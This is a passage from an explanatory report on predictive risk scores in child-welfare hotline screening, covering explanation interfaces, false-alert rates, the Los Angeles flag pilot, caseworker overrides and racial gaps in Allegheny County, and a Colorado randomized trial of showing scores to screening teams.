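The researchers then designed five screens. The main one listed the facts that had raised or lowered a child's score, with a red or blue bar beside each to show how much. They calculated the bars with a method called SHAP, which divides a prediction among the facts that went into it. For a logistic regression, if the facts are treated as independent of one another, the contribution of fact j to the child's total z is:

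cⱼ = bⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)

Here, bⱼ is the model's weight, xⱼ is the child's value, and x̄ⱼ is the average value among referred children. Suppose each earlier referral has a weight of 0.3 and the average referred child has had four. A child with two gets a contribution of 0.3 × (2 − 4) = −0.6, which appears as a blue bar. Having two previous referrals lowers this child's score relative to the average referred child's, although a screener may find them worrying.

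Another screen, the "sandbox", let users change facts and see what happened to the score. A third showed the histories of similar children. The remaining two showed which facts mattered most to the model overall and what typically happened to children at each score.

Before the formal test, staff rejected the screen that showed similar children. They said their profession discourages deciding one case by its resemblance to another, because this can lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. They also worried that colleagues would take the sandbox as advice. Changing "parent receives benefits" might lower the score, but that doesn't mean ending the benefits would make the child safer. Some staff had asked to see what could change about a child to reduce the risk, but the model had learned correlations and could not show this. An agency that wants to recommend services needs to know what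 would reduce the risk, and a better explanation of the risk score will not show that.

In the formal test, 13 screeners worked through case descriptions with scores and the four remaining screens. They said the list of factors was helpful in 91.8% of their 73 case analyses, compared with 20.5% for the screen about typical outcomes and 16.4% for the sandbox. Nobody called the ranking of factors across the whole model helpful. The screeners evidently wanted to know about the specific family and had little interest in how the model worked in general.

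They also complained that the first version listed more than 400 factors, many with no weight, so the designers cut the default view to ten. The child's age appeared several times, both as a number and as age bands, and the bars could seem to contradict each other. One participant objected that two missing dates of birth, which appeared as a strongly protective factor, were something "I can't imagine is protective." The bar may have accurately described the model's calculation. Perhaps missing dates were more common in reports where the agency knew little about the family and rarely removed the child. But nobody at a screening meeting could sensibly act on that information.

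The 91.8% figure measures how useful the list felt. Zytek and colleagues did not test whether the screeners' decisions improved. They used synthetic records for the factors, so the cases had no real outcomes. The most common reason screeners gave for trusting a prediction was that the score agreed with their own intuition. A list of ten factors could make this worse, since it will nearly always include something that supports what the screener already thinks.

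In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) discussed a wider set of ideas with people who had used a score for years. They interviewed 12 call screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County during two visits and discussed ten possible changes to the screening tool, using sketches to show most of them. The researchers were independent of the county and had not built its model.

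Workers liked the proposals that would help them understand a disagreement with the score. Six of the eight who saw a display of the facts the model had and had not considered found it helpful, as did six of the seven who saw a prompt about factors they might have missed. But a list of factors was not enough. One sketch described a report as the mother's fourth referral, and a screener immediately asked, "What is in the report?" She explained that feuding neighbours or relatives sometimes report each other repeatedly. The model may count four reports of children playing outside the same as four reports of injuries.

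All eight workers who considered the idea wanted some control over what went into the score. They said the county's procedure required them to include people who had no bearing on the child's safety, such as distant relatives and even dead family members, and they believed these people raised scores. Removing a dead relative from the calculation seems reasonable, but a worker who can remove facts can also keep removing them until the score matches a decision they have already made. A county that offered this control would need to save the original score and record every change.

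Like their colleagues in Colorado, the workers were uneasy about judging a family by what happened to similar families. They were also uncomfortable with statistical measures of uncertainty. All five workers who discussed what the tool predicts agreed that it is a different kind of risk from the one they assess. One said that screeners ask whether a child will be harmed in the near future, not whether a court will remove the child. An explanation can make this mismatch more obvious, but removing it would require changing what the tool predicts or how the prediction is used.

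Explanations therefore solve part of the problem. They can correct a screener's false guess about what the model counted and point the screener to a forgotten record. But they also carry some risk, because several experiments that Kawakami and colleagues cite found that explanations led people to rely more on a wrong prediction. It is still unclear how explanations affect child-welfare screeners' actual decisions.

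### Why most alerts about rare harm are false

A dashboard can let the user decide which cases deserve attention. An alert system uses a threshold to select them, so its usefulness depends on what share of the flagged families are really in trouble. That share is often surprisingly low, even when the model is accurate.

Take 10,000 children, of whom 1%, or 100, will suffer a serious injury. Suppose that a model catches 80% of them and wrongly flags only 5% of the rest. It sends 80 correct alerts. The other 9,900 children produce 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false alerts, because 5% of a very large group is still a lot of children. A supervisor therefore receives 575 alerts, of which 80 are correct, or 14%. In general, with base rate b, detection rate s and false-alarm rate f:

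positive predictive value = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. The same model's alerts would be correct 64% of the time if 10% of the children were going to be injured, but less than 2% of the time if only 0.1% were. To make half the alerts correct at a base rate of 1%, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.8% without missing any more of the children who will be injured.

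The model still has some value despite this. A child with an alert has a 14% chance of injury, compared with 1% for all the children and about 0.2% for those without an alert. Whether that is good enough depends on what the alert leads to. A 14% chance is an excellent reason for a supervisor to spend twenty minutes reading the file, but it would be appalling to remove a child on that basis.

Los Angeles County ran into this problem with an earlier pilot called AURA. Secondary accounts of the county's 2017 report give 171 true alerts and 3,829 false ones, a positive predictive value of 4.3%, or about 22 false alerts for every true one. Even a model that isn't especially crude can produce such a result when the outcome is rare, as the most serious injuries to children are. The invented model above, with its 80% detection rate, would do no better if the base rate were about 0.3%.

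If each alert had led to a twenty-minute review, supervisors would have spent just under eight hours for each of the 171 children correctly identified. Many people would consider that time well spent. But the formula leaves out the effect of false alerts on attention: a supervisor who has read 22 files and found nothing may not read the next one very carefully. If each alert had led to an unannounced visit instead, most of the burden would have fallen on the 3,829 families.

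Illinois had a different problem with Rapid Safety Feedback, a system that scored children for their risk of serious harm. The Chicago Tribune reported that more than 4,100 children had scores of 90% or higher. If those scores were true probabilities, we would expect at least 3,690 of the children to suffer serious harm, which is implausible for such a rare outcome. Either the model greatly exaggerated the risk, or staff were reading a ranking as a probability.

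The two failures need different remedies, though they feel much the same to a worker, who gets far too many warnings either way. An agency with too many false alerts can raise the threshold and accept that it will miss more children. If the percentages are wrong, raising the threshold leaves those still on workers' screens just as misleading. The agency has to correct the percentages using what actually happened to the children, or stop displaying them. Wisconsin's experience suggests a plain category can be safer than a badly calibrated percentage.

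### A flag for supervisors in Los Angeles

Los Angeles later tried again with a different design. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, an August 2022 report by the model's own developers, Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, describes a pilot that began a year earlier in the county's Belvedere, Lancaster and Santa Fe Springs offices.

The new model covered only families the county was already investigating. California's social services department had advised against using a model at any specific decision point, so the developers placed theirs between the decision to investigate and the decision about what to do next. It ran every night and predicted whether a child would enter foster care within 24 months. If an investigation scored in the top 10% and involved a child aged ten or younger, the words "enhanced support" appeared beside it in a management report that supervisors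 already used.

The tool flagged 10% of investigations, and nobody saw a numerical score. The developers chose the flag's wording with county staff and community partners because it did not attach a harmful label to the family. Both supervisors and the social worker on the case could see the flag. Supervisors could also open a short history of any family under investigation, flagged or not. The history highlighted 16 items that supervisors had said they often searched for and found slow to collect from the county's old computer system. The developers left out the model's weights, which they considered of little use to frontline staff. They warn that in a model with hundreds of overlapping facts, one fact's weight does not show its separate effect on the risk.

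The developers tested the model on past investigations, and its results were much better than AURA's. In the test data, 13.8% of children entered foster care within 24 months. Of the children the model would have flagged, 56.9% entered care in that time, and the flagged group included 40.8% of all the children placed. Here are the approximate results for 10,000 children, alongside the invented model's.

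| Per 10,000 children | Invented model, serious injury | Los Angeles model, foster care |
|---|---|---|
| Children with the outcome | 100 | 1,380 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 563 |
| False alerts | 495 | 427 |
| Children missed | 20 | 817 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 57% |

The Los Angeles model wrongly flags about 5% of the children who will not be placed in foster care, the same proportion as the invented model, and it catches only half as large a share of those who will. Its alerts are still four times as likely to be correct, because foster care is much more common among investigated families than serious injury is among children in general. AURA's poor record and the new model's better one therefore can't be compared as measures of the same skill. Much of the improvement may come from predicting a more common event in a group the county had already selected.

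The county's own decisions also partly determine whether a child enters foster care. About a third of the children who were placed entered care as a result of the investigation then under way, which left little time for preventive services. For those children, the model was in effect predicting how the current investigation would end. A flag may also lead a supervisor to look harder at the family and remove a child who would otherwise have stayed at home, which would make the prediction look correct. During the pilot, the county monitored removals and other decisions for dramatic shifts, which was sensible but could still miss a modest shift.

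The developers checked the model against death records to see whether it also identified children in physical danger. Of 19 children who died by homicide and fitted the pilot's age rule, 10 (53%) would have been flagged during an earlier investigation, compared with 9.9% of children who did not die. The difference is large but rests on very few deaths. Because child homicide is so rare, and those ten were among thousands of children the model would have flagged, an "enhanced support" flag is of almost no use for predicting whether a particular child will be killed.

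The flag was about equally accurate for the county's three largest racial groups. Among flagged children, 58% of Black children, 56% of Hispanic children and 53% of White children later entered care. But Black children were more likely to be in a flagged investigation. The developers hope this will bring services to families the system has served badly. It could equally bring those families more scrutiny, depending on what supervisors do with the flag.

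The county left that largely to them. It listed possible responses: reading the family's history with the social worker before the first visit, calling a meeting of everyone involved, consulting a senior manager early, or asking for quicker help from a community organisation. Managers did not require any of these, so staff could fit the response to the family, which a fixed procedure might not have allowed. But a supervisor could also see the flag and carry on as before. Unless the county records which responses followed which flags, it will struggle, as Wisconsin did, to find out why the tool did or did not help.

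The 2022 report includes some outside checks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University recalculated the model's accuracy by race and got consistent results, and two professors who reviewed the ethics at the project's request found no concerns beyond those that existing practice already raised. The research organisation Mathematica collected staff feedback for a separate report. None of this work measured whether flagged children were safer or more likely to stay at home. The developers write that enhanced support could prevent removals, which was the purpose of the pilot but had not yet been shown.

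New York City has taken a firmer approach with its model of severe harm, in which an alert leads to a defined review of the case. Requiring a review means that somebody acts on every alert, and it gives evaluators a known response to study. It also commits staff time. Los Angeles investigated reports about 86,000 children in 2021, so flagging the top 10% would cover roughly 8,600 children a year. The county built its tool because supervisors were already short of time and often new to the job. If they had to review every flagged family, the county would have to set the threshold based on how many reviews they could do properly as well as how much risk it was willing to miss.

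## Do workers defer to the model or overrule it?

A supervisor who is required to review a case will open the file, but may still accept a prediction that the file contradicts. Bristol's council and the official in charge of the American grants both defend their tools by pointing out that a person makes the decision. That defence works only if the person disagrees with the model when the model is wrong.

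### Four explanations for one override rate

The Douglas teams rarely showed automation bias, which here means trusting the score over plain evidence against it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides this bias into errors of omission, where a worker fails to act because the system raised no warning, and errors of commission, where a worker acts on a false warning. A screener would make an error of omission by closing a report of a fresh burn on a toddler's arm because the score was only 3.

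Selective adherence means following the model's output mainly when it agrees with what the worker already believes. A screener who thinks parents on a certain housing estate neglect their children might accept a risk score of 17 for a family who live there, but look for reasons to dismiss the same score for a doctor's family. The score then makes the screener's prejudice look objective without correcting it.

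Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than the person using it. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), an Allegheny supervisor described running the model several times on one report and seeing the score fall from 14 to 7, although the inputs did not seem to have changed. A supervisor who then ignored every later score would be showing algorithm aversion.

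Workers sometimes have good reason to overrule the score, though. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*) observed an Allegheny caseworker handling a report that scored 20. A judge had told the agency to look into the family, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no use in an investigation and wanted to screen the report out. The disagreement was justified even if the score was accurate about the family's history.

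An agency's records usually show only whether each decision matched the model's output. Suppose that the model is wrong in a share e of cases. Workers override it in a share r of the cases where it is right and a share w of the cases where it is wrong. The overall override rate is:

override rate = (1 − e)r + ew

Ideally, workers would never override the model when it is right (r = 0) and always override it when it is wrong (w = 1). Automation bias makes w too low, aversion makes r too high, and selective adherence makes both depend on what the worker thinks of the family. The overall override rate combines r and w, so two offices can have the same rate even if one corrects far more errors. If the model is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, an office that overrides exactly those 20 has an override rate of 20%. An office that overrides 20 cases at random has the same rate, but on average it would correct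 4 errors and introduce 16 new ones.

A high agreement rate doesn't show that workers used the model. If a model and a screener each independently pick 45% of reports for investigation, they will agree on about half the reports (0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505). Screeners like the Douglas teams have much of the information the model uses, so they would agree with it more often than that even without using it.

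To separate r from w, a researcher needs to know when the model was wrong. Later outcomes don't reliably show this, because whether a child enters foster care depends partly on whether the county investigated. A fault in Allegheny's software gave researchers an unusual way to identify errors without relying on those outcomes.

### When Allegheny's screen showed the wrong scores

Some time after it launched the tool in August 2016, the county discovered that its software had been miscalculating some of the model's inputs. When a screener ran the model, the live database queries sometimes wrongly returned zero, so the model could score a family with several earlier referrals as if it had none. Because some inputs raise the score and others lower it, a false zero could make the score too high or too low. A less serious mismatch arose when details changed after the call, for instance when staff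 identified a different person as the perpetrator.

De-Arteaga and her colleagues compared screeners' decisions with both the scores the screeners saw and the scores the model should have produced. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports.

Screeners had taken the tool into account. The county investigated about 45% of these reports both before and after the launch, but it chose them differently. At the time, a report received a "mandatory screen-in" label if any child scored 18 or more for risk of removal, and screening it out required a supervisor's approval. Among reports whose correct scores met this condition, the share the county investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards.

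But when the displayed score was wrong, decisions followed the correct score more closely than the one on the screen.

| What the screen showed | Whether it was right | Share screened in |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Correct or too high | About 30% |
| Mandatory screen-in label | All labelled reports | 66% |
| Mandatory screen-in label | Label should not have appeared | 57% |

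Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated those with understated scores about twice as often as the rest, so they were not deferring blindly to the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among reports that qualified for the mandatory label, the share screened in was about the same whatever score appeared, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

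The investigations give some support to the screeners' choices. Of the investigated reports with understated scores of 11 to 15, the agency accepted more than half for services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. The investigators had not seen the scores, so they were not just repeating the screeners' reading of them. But they did see the families' histories, and a long history may influence investigators for the same reasons it influences screeners.

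The human check protected some families better than others. When the displayed score was too high, screeners clearly corrected for it only in the top range. A family whose score should have been 7 but appeared as 13 seems to have gained little from having a person make the decision. The same researchers later analysed the fault with regression methods in a second paper called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). They conclude that workers overrode the tool appropriately in most cases but showed a slight tendency towards automation bias where screening out needed a supervisor's approval.

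This is good evidence against blind deference, and it comes from trained staff deciding about real children. But the test was fairly easy. Most of the displayed scores were equal or very close to the correct ones, and screeners could hear the caller's account and look at the county's records, which contained the right figures. A screener who read the file and gave the score little weight would have produced much the same pattern without realising that a score was wrong.

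The "correct" score is also correct only in that the software calculated it properly. If the model overrates the danger in families who have used many public services, the correct score overrates it too. The fault therefore cannot show whether screeners notice a mistake that the developers built into the model, particularly if the records they see encourage the same mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners benefited from having learned to read the records before they had a score, and ask whether people hired later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* gives some reason to worry. It reports that less experienced screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had done the job without scores. Following the scores more closely is not necessarily worse, and the senior workers were also far more likely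 to send a report for investigation whatever its score. But an agency gradually loses the people who can do the work unaided. Of the nine Allegheny screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed five years after the launch, four had never done the job without the tool.

### What disagreement did to the racial gap

Workers who overrule a model might reduce its biases or add their own. To examine this, Cheng and colleagues compared Allegheny's actual decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy based on the model's score alone, which would have screened in every child who scored 15 or more and nobody else. The county never proposed this policy. The researchers chose 15 because the tool's "high risk" band started there and because the policy would have screened in about as many children as the county did.

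*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the original paper's calculations with new data from the county. The county sent the data soon after the researchers finished the original paper, and told them that its own analysis used a different dataset and different exclusions.

| Data | Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
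|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Model alone | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20 points |
| Original | Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| Corrected | Model alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Corrected | Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

In both versions, the workers' decisions produced less than half the gap that the model alone would have. The original analysis also covered other cut-offs from 10 to 20, and the workers' gap was smaller than the model's at each one.

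It would be a mistake to read this as proof of good judgement, because random decisions would also have narrowed the gap. If workers reversed the model's decision in a share q of cases, chosen by lottery, then:

new gap = (1 − 2q) × old gap

If workers reversed 30% of the model's decisions at random, its 17.9-point gap would shrink to 7.2 points, almost exactly the observed figure. The response of Allegheny's staff to the software fault is strong evidence that they weren't choosing at random, but the smaller gap alone cannot show whether they overruled the model for good reasons.

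Cheng and colleagues interviewed and observed nine caseworkers and four supervisors, most of whom thought the tool overestimated the risk for families with long public records and underestimated it for families without them. One caseworker pointed out that people with private insurance go to private therapists, whose notes never reach the county. Black families in the county tend to have more contact with public agencies, so workers who discounted this contact would narrow the racial gap even if they never thought about race. Five caseworkers said they did consider a family's race, to allow for bias in who gets reported. One showed the researchers the case of a white fifteen-year-old who needed nine root canals and seven fillings. His dentist had spent years trying to get him to come in but had not reported the family, and the caseworker believed this was because the boy was white.

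Workers also overruled the model in order to investigate. In one case, a friend reported a single mother for using drugs and neglecting her four children. The caseworker regarded the score of 11 as low but recommended an investigation because of the combination of the drug allegation, the children's ages, an earlier truancy report and serious dental problems. The caseworker said that only one or two of these would not have been enough.

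These are sensible reasons, but a smaller gap is fair only if the larger one was unwarranted. If more Black children were in danger or in need of help, a higher rate of investigation could be justified, and narrowing the gap could leave some of them without protection. It would therefore help to know whether the workers' decisions were more accurate than the model's, but correcting the data changed the answer. In the original analysis, the model alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. After the correction, the model was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think they can say which was more accurate.

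The measure is questionable in any case. It counts a decision to investigate as right if the child went into foster care within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months. This penalises a worker who sends an investigator to a family with an urgent problem that the visit then fixes.

The comparison also favors workers using the tool, because it measures them against a policy that the county never adopted. Fogliato and colleagues found that the tool neither widened nor narrowed racial gaps compared with practice before its launch. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls it ironic that screeners now have to reduce the biases of a tool that has made their decisions more complicated.

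### Agreeing because somebody is counting

Workers can also follow a score they do not believe. Kawakami and her colleagues watched Allegheny's staff take calls, run the model and make decisions, then interviewed all thirteen participants. Several felt pressure not to disagree with the tool too often. They had attended or heard about monthly meetings where the county's analysts discussed how often staff overrode the mandatory label. Nobody knew of an official limit, but in some months workers felt they had crossed an unspoken one. Some said they occasionally sent a report for investigation against their own judgement, and one explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

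When workers follow the model because they are worried about their manager, the record looks the same as automation bias, but the remedy is different. Training them to be more sceptical of the model would not help if they already doubt it. Monitoring also makes override counts harder to interpret. Once workers know that managers are counting overrides, a fall may mean that the model has improved, that staff trust it more, or only that they have learned to keep the number down.

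Disagreeing with the tool also takes more work than agreeing, because a supervisor who overrides the high-risk label has to write an explanation. The tool's designers wanted this step to slow people down and make them reflect, which is reasonable when the decision might leave a child in danger. The supervisors found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Some who received replies felt that the county was only explaining why the score had been right. Workers told Kawakami and colleagues that over the years they had become less likely to disagree with the tool, partly because they had given up on improving it.

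The decision to investigate also affects the caseworkers who carry out the investigation. They sometimes complained to one supervisor about visits that seemed pointless. The supervisor struggled to answer them because the score was the reason for the visits, and the caseworkers were not allowed to see it.

Staff knew little about how the model worked, and this was partly deliberate. The county publishes technical documents about the tool but gave screeners minimal information, because the designers feared that screeners would enter data strategically to get the score they wanted. So staff experimented by betting on scores before running the model, and sometimes by running it with and without a particular relative to see how the score changed.

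This taught workers a good deal about the score, but some of what they learned was wrong. They correctly believed that repeated referrals and younger victims raised it. Many also thought larger families scored higher, but the model gave a negative weight to the number of children and positive weights to the numbers of parents, victims and alleged perpetrators. One screener told the researchers that the allegation had no effect, then added new allegations to an old report and saw the score rise. A worker who discounts a high score because "it's just a big family" is trying to find a good reason to disagree, but that reason may be false.

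The workers' decisions were often better justified when they relied on facts about the family that the model lacked. In one case, they discounted a high score that seemed to come from the father's records, because he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, they investigated despite a low score because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative, and the model had no information about the visit. An agency can support this kind of disagreement by telling staff which people and records the model uses, without revealing every weight.

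### Does the worker follow advice that fits a stereotype?

Interviews are a poor way to detect selective adherence, since few people would admit to it or even notice it. The Douglas County teams showed the general pattern by never questioning a score that matched their own view, but we can't tell from the transcripts whether they applied it differently to different families. An experiment can test this, because the researcher can change one fact about the person and keep everything else the same.

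In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments about teachers, each with at least 605 participants. Each participant received a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The researchers found no evidence that participants followed the algorithm more often than the expert, as they would have if people deferred specially to machines.

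However, the comparison would show no difference if workers deferred to any confident advice, whether it came from a model or an expert. That deference would still be a problem for an agency when the score was bad.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, repeated the test and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports that people were more inclined to follow the advice when it matched a group stereotype by predicting poor performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference, so the algorithm's supposed neutrality did not restrain the prejudice.

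For the third experiment, the researchers recruited 1,345 Dutch civil servants. They again found no automation bias, and this time they found no selective adherence. Professionals may be less prone to selective adherence, but the result may also reflect the study's timing, shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Civil servants who had been reading about the scandal for months may have been unusually careful with a prediction about a member of a minority. The sample differed from the earlier one in both occupation and recent experience, so the researchers could not determine from this experiment which of the two mattered, or whether any caution lasted.

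The participants weren't making decisions about children, and their wrong answers harmed nobody, but the results are still a reason for caution about Allegheny's average figures. Staff could overrule a model often, usually for good reasons, and still give some families the benefit of the doubt more readily than others.

### Is a person at the end of the process enough?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues that governments should stop assuming that human oversight of algorithms works. He writes that most research suggests people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases or make up for its inflexibility. He also argues that requiring ineffective oversight does harm, because it makes officials feel safe adopting a bad tool and reduces the accountability of the vendors and policymakers responsible for it.

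Allegheny is a partial exception to the first objection, since its screeners did make up for many wrong scores, but it also illustrates the second. According to Cheng and colleagues, the tool produced wrong scores for some reports from August 2016 until December 2017. Screeners compensated one family at a time, which did not fix the software. If the county had taken their sensible decisions as a sign that the tool was working, the fault could have lasted even longer. When staff doubt that their objections reach anyone, as Allegheny's did, the agency will not learn that a model is bad, even if staff are good at correcting for its errors.

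The wider research on people and algorithms is less encouraging than the evidence from the Allegheny fault. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average performances divided by the standard deviation and adjusted for small samples.

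People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss appeared in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as hotline screeners do. Adding an explanation or the system's confidence made no significant difference.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. For classifying pictures of birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing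 when to trust their own answer.

In child protection, this would mean that a human check works best where workers are better than the model, and that a county whose model is better than its workers should perhaps let the model decide. But a screening model predicts later removal, which is only part of what the screener has to judge. The experiments also needed a right answer to score people and machines against, and screening has no agreed one. Even on the imperfect measure available in Allegheny, a correction to the data changed which performed better.

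The loss relative to the better performer also matters less when an agency is unwilling to let a model decide by itself, because its choice is then between workers with a score and workers without one. On that comparison the experiments favour the tools, although their participants included students and online workers, and most of the tasks were very different from child welfare decisions.

Newer systems have not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers about people working with generative AI, which produces text or images. People again did better with AI's help than alone (g = 0.53), and people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. This time, results were better where the AI gave an explanation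 or where people and AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers warn that these associations may reflect other features of the experiments, and that their checks of the automated method were small. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the findings apply more to a chatbot that advises a social worker than to a score from 1 to 20.

An agency that wants to rely on its staff to catch the model's errors could test whether they do. It could give them closed reports, some with the real score and others with an altered one, and vary the family's race while keeping the rest of the file the same. The test would estimate how often staff follow a false score, how often they reject a sound one, and whether either rate depends on the family's race. Staff may be more careful, or more afraid to close a report, when they are deciding a live case. Even so, the test would give the agency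 better evidence than its override rate, without exposing any family to a false score.

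## Do families fare better when workers see the score?

Whether a score is worth having depends on how the children fare afterwards. Override rates cannot show this, because a team may disagree with a score and still look harder at the family as a result. In two American trials, researchers randomly chose which cases came with a visible score, and both research teams report benefits.

### Hospital visits in Colorado

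Grimon and Mills ran their trial in one of Colorado's largest counties, where teams of about five workers meet each morning to decide which reports to investigate. The trial lasted from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. The software randomly assigned each household to one of two groups the first time it came up, and the household stayed in that group if someone reported it again. Teams could look up the score for households in the first group, while the same screen showed no score for households in the second.

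Workers did not have to consult the tool, but their notes record the score in at least 73% of the discussions where it was available. Whether or not workers looked at the score, the main comparison estimates the effect of making it available, which is what a county can decide.

Foster-care placements would have been a poor test, since the agency itself makes those decisions. Grimon and Mills instead linked the children to hospital records from the whole state and counted six kinds of visit that go with maltreatment, starting 30 days after the first report. They combined the six into a harm index. For each kind of visit, they subtracted the control group's average from the child's count and divided by the control group's standard deviation, which gives a value z. The index is then

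h = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₅ + z₆) / 6

rescaled so that its own standard deviation in the control group is 1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare event, such as a doctor's diagnosis of maltreatment, as much weight as a common one.

| Outcome per child | Average without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Admissions with an injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
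| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Visits involving drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Diagnoses of maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. There were about 17 injury admissions per 100 children when workers did not see the score and 13 when they did. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 43% to a rise of about 2%, so the trial is compatible with a very large benefit and, just barely, with none. Children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than the rest, and the effect of showing workers the score was about a ninth of that gap.

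Several findings support this result. All six measures moved in the same direction. For 11% of the children in the score group, workers tried to look up the score but a temporary fault prevented them, and those children did about as well as the control group. Total hospital visits did not fall significantly, which makes it less likely that families were simply avoiding doctors.

There are other reasons for caution about the trial. Grimon and Mills registered the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them, and only the combined result in the table has a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold. Other ways of combining the visits gave similar results, the weakest with a p-value of 0.10.

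Much of the effect also comes from a few children with very high harm scores. About 1.5% of the control group fell in the worst 1% of the whole sample, and workers' access to the risk score cut that share by 60%, or about 20 children. Harm scores in this top 1% range from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above average. If each group held half the children, a single child at 29 would shift a group's average by 0.012 standard deviations, a quarter of the effect. These may be the children a county most wants to protect, but an estimate that depends on so few of them could differ in another trial.

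Grimon and Mills lowered their estimate of the fall in injuries from 29% in the January 2025 version of their paper to 21% in the February 2026 version. The later version leaves out 544 children whose reports went to an overflow group that never used the tool. It also corrects a software error that had made the reduction in health gaps between social groups look highly statistically significant. Those gaps still appear to shrink by 50 to 80%, but the revised estimates are also consistent with no change.

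The trial detected no change in new reports or removals, but it had little power to detect effects on the agency's own outcomes. It had only about a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change in removals.

### How could the score help if workers did not follow it?

The children did better even though the county investigated no more families than before, and no more of the high-scoring ones. In both groups, the county was about as likely to investigate a child with a score of 20 as a child with a far lower score. Any benefit must therefore have come from choosing differently which children to investigate among those with similar scores.

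Grimon and Mills propose that the score summarised the family's history, which freed the team to think about other things. Take the two siblings whose teacher reported them hungry and unwashed, with a score of 17. A team that saw the score would already know the family's history was serious, so it could spend less time assessing the old file and more time asking whether the children had been left alone before Saturday night, or which parent had them that weekend.

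The best evidence for this account comes from which children the teams chose to investigate. Because the software assigned households at random, the two groups of children faced the same dangers on average before anyone made a decision. Among children whom teams decided not to investigate, those in the score group later suffered less harm, by 0.06 standard deviations, which would mean that teams who saw the score were better at recognising who was safe. However, the standard error was 0.033, so the difference falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result for children whom teams did send investigators to see is clearer: investigators found injuries on about 11% of them in the score group, compared with 6% in the other group. Investigators did not normally know the score, so they had no reason to look harder for injuries in the score group.

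The evidence about attention is weaker. Grimon and Mills grouped certain words in the teams' typed notes. Notes written with the score available were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" (p = 0.039). They also trained a model to predict from a note's topics whether the team had the score. Its AUC was about 0.55, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The discussions changed only slightly, and a mention of custody in a note doesn't prove that custody affected the decision.

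Nearly all the benefit appeared in difficult reports: those where the notes expressed uncertainty, those that took at least 15 minutes, and those about children with a recent hospital visit. This also fits the theory, since freeing up a team's time helps little when the team finds a report obvious. But children in difficult reports also suffer more harm in general, so there was more harm to prevent.

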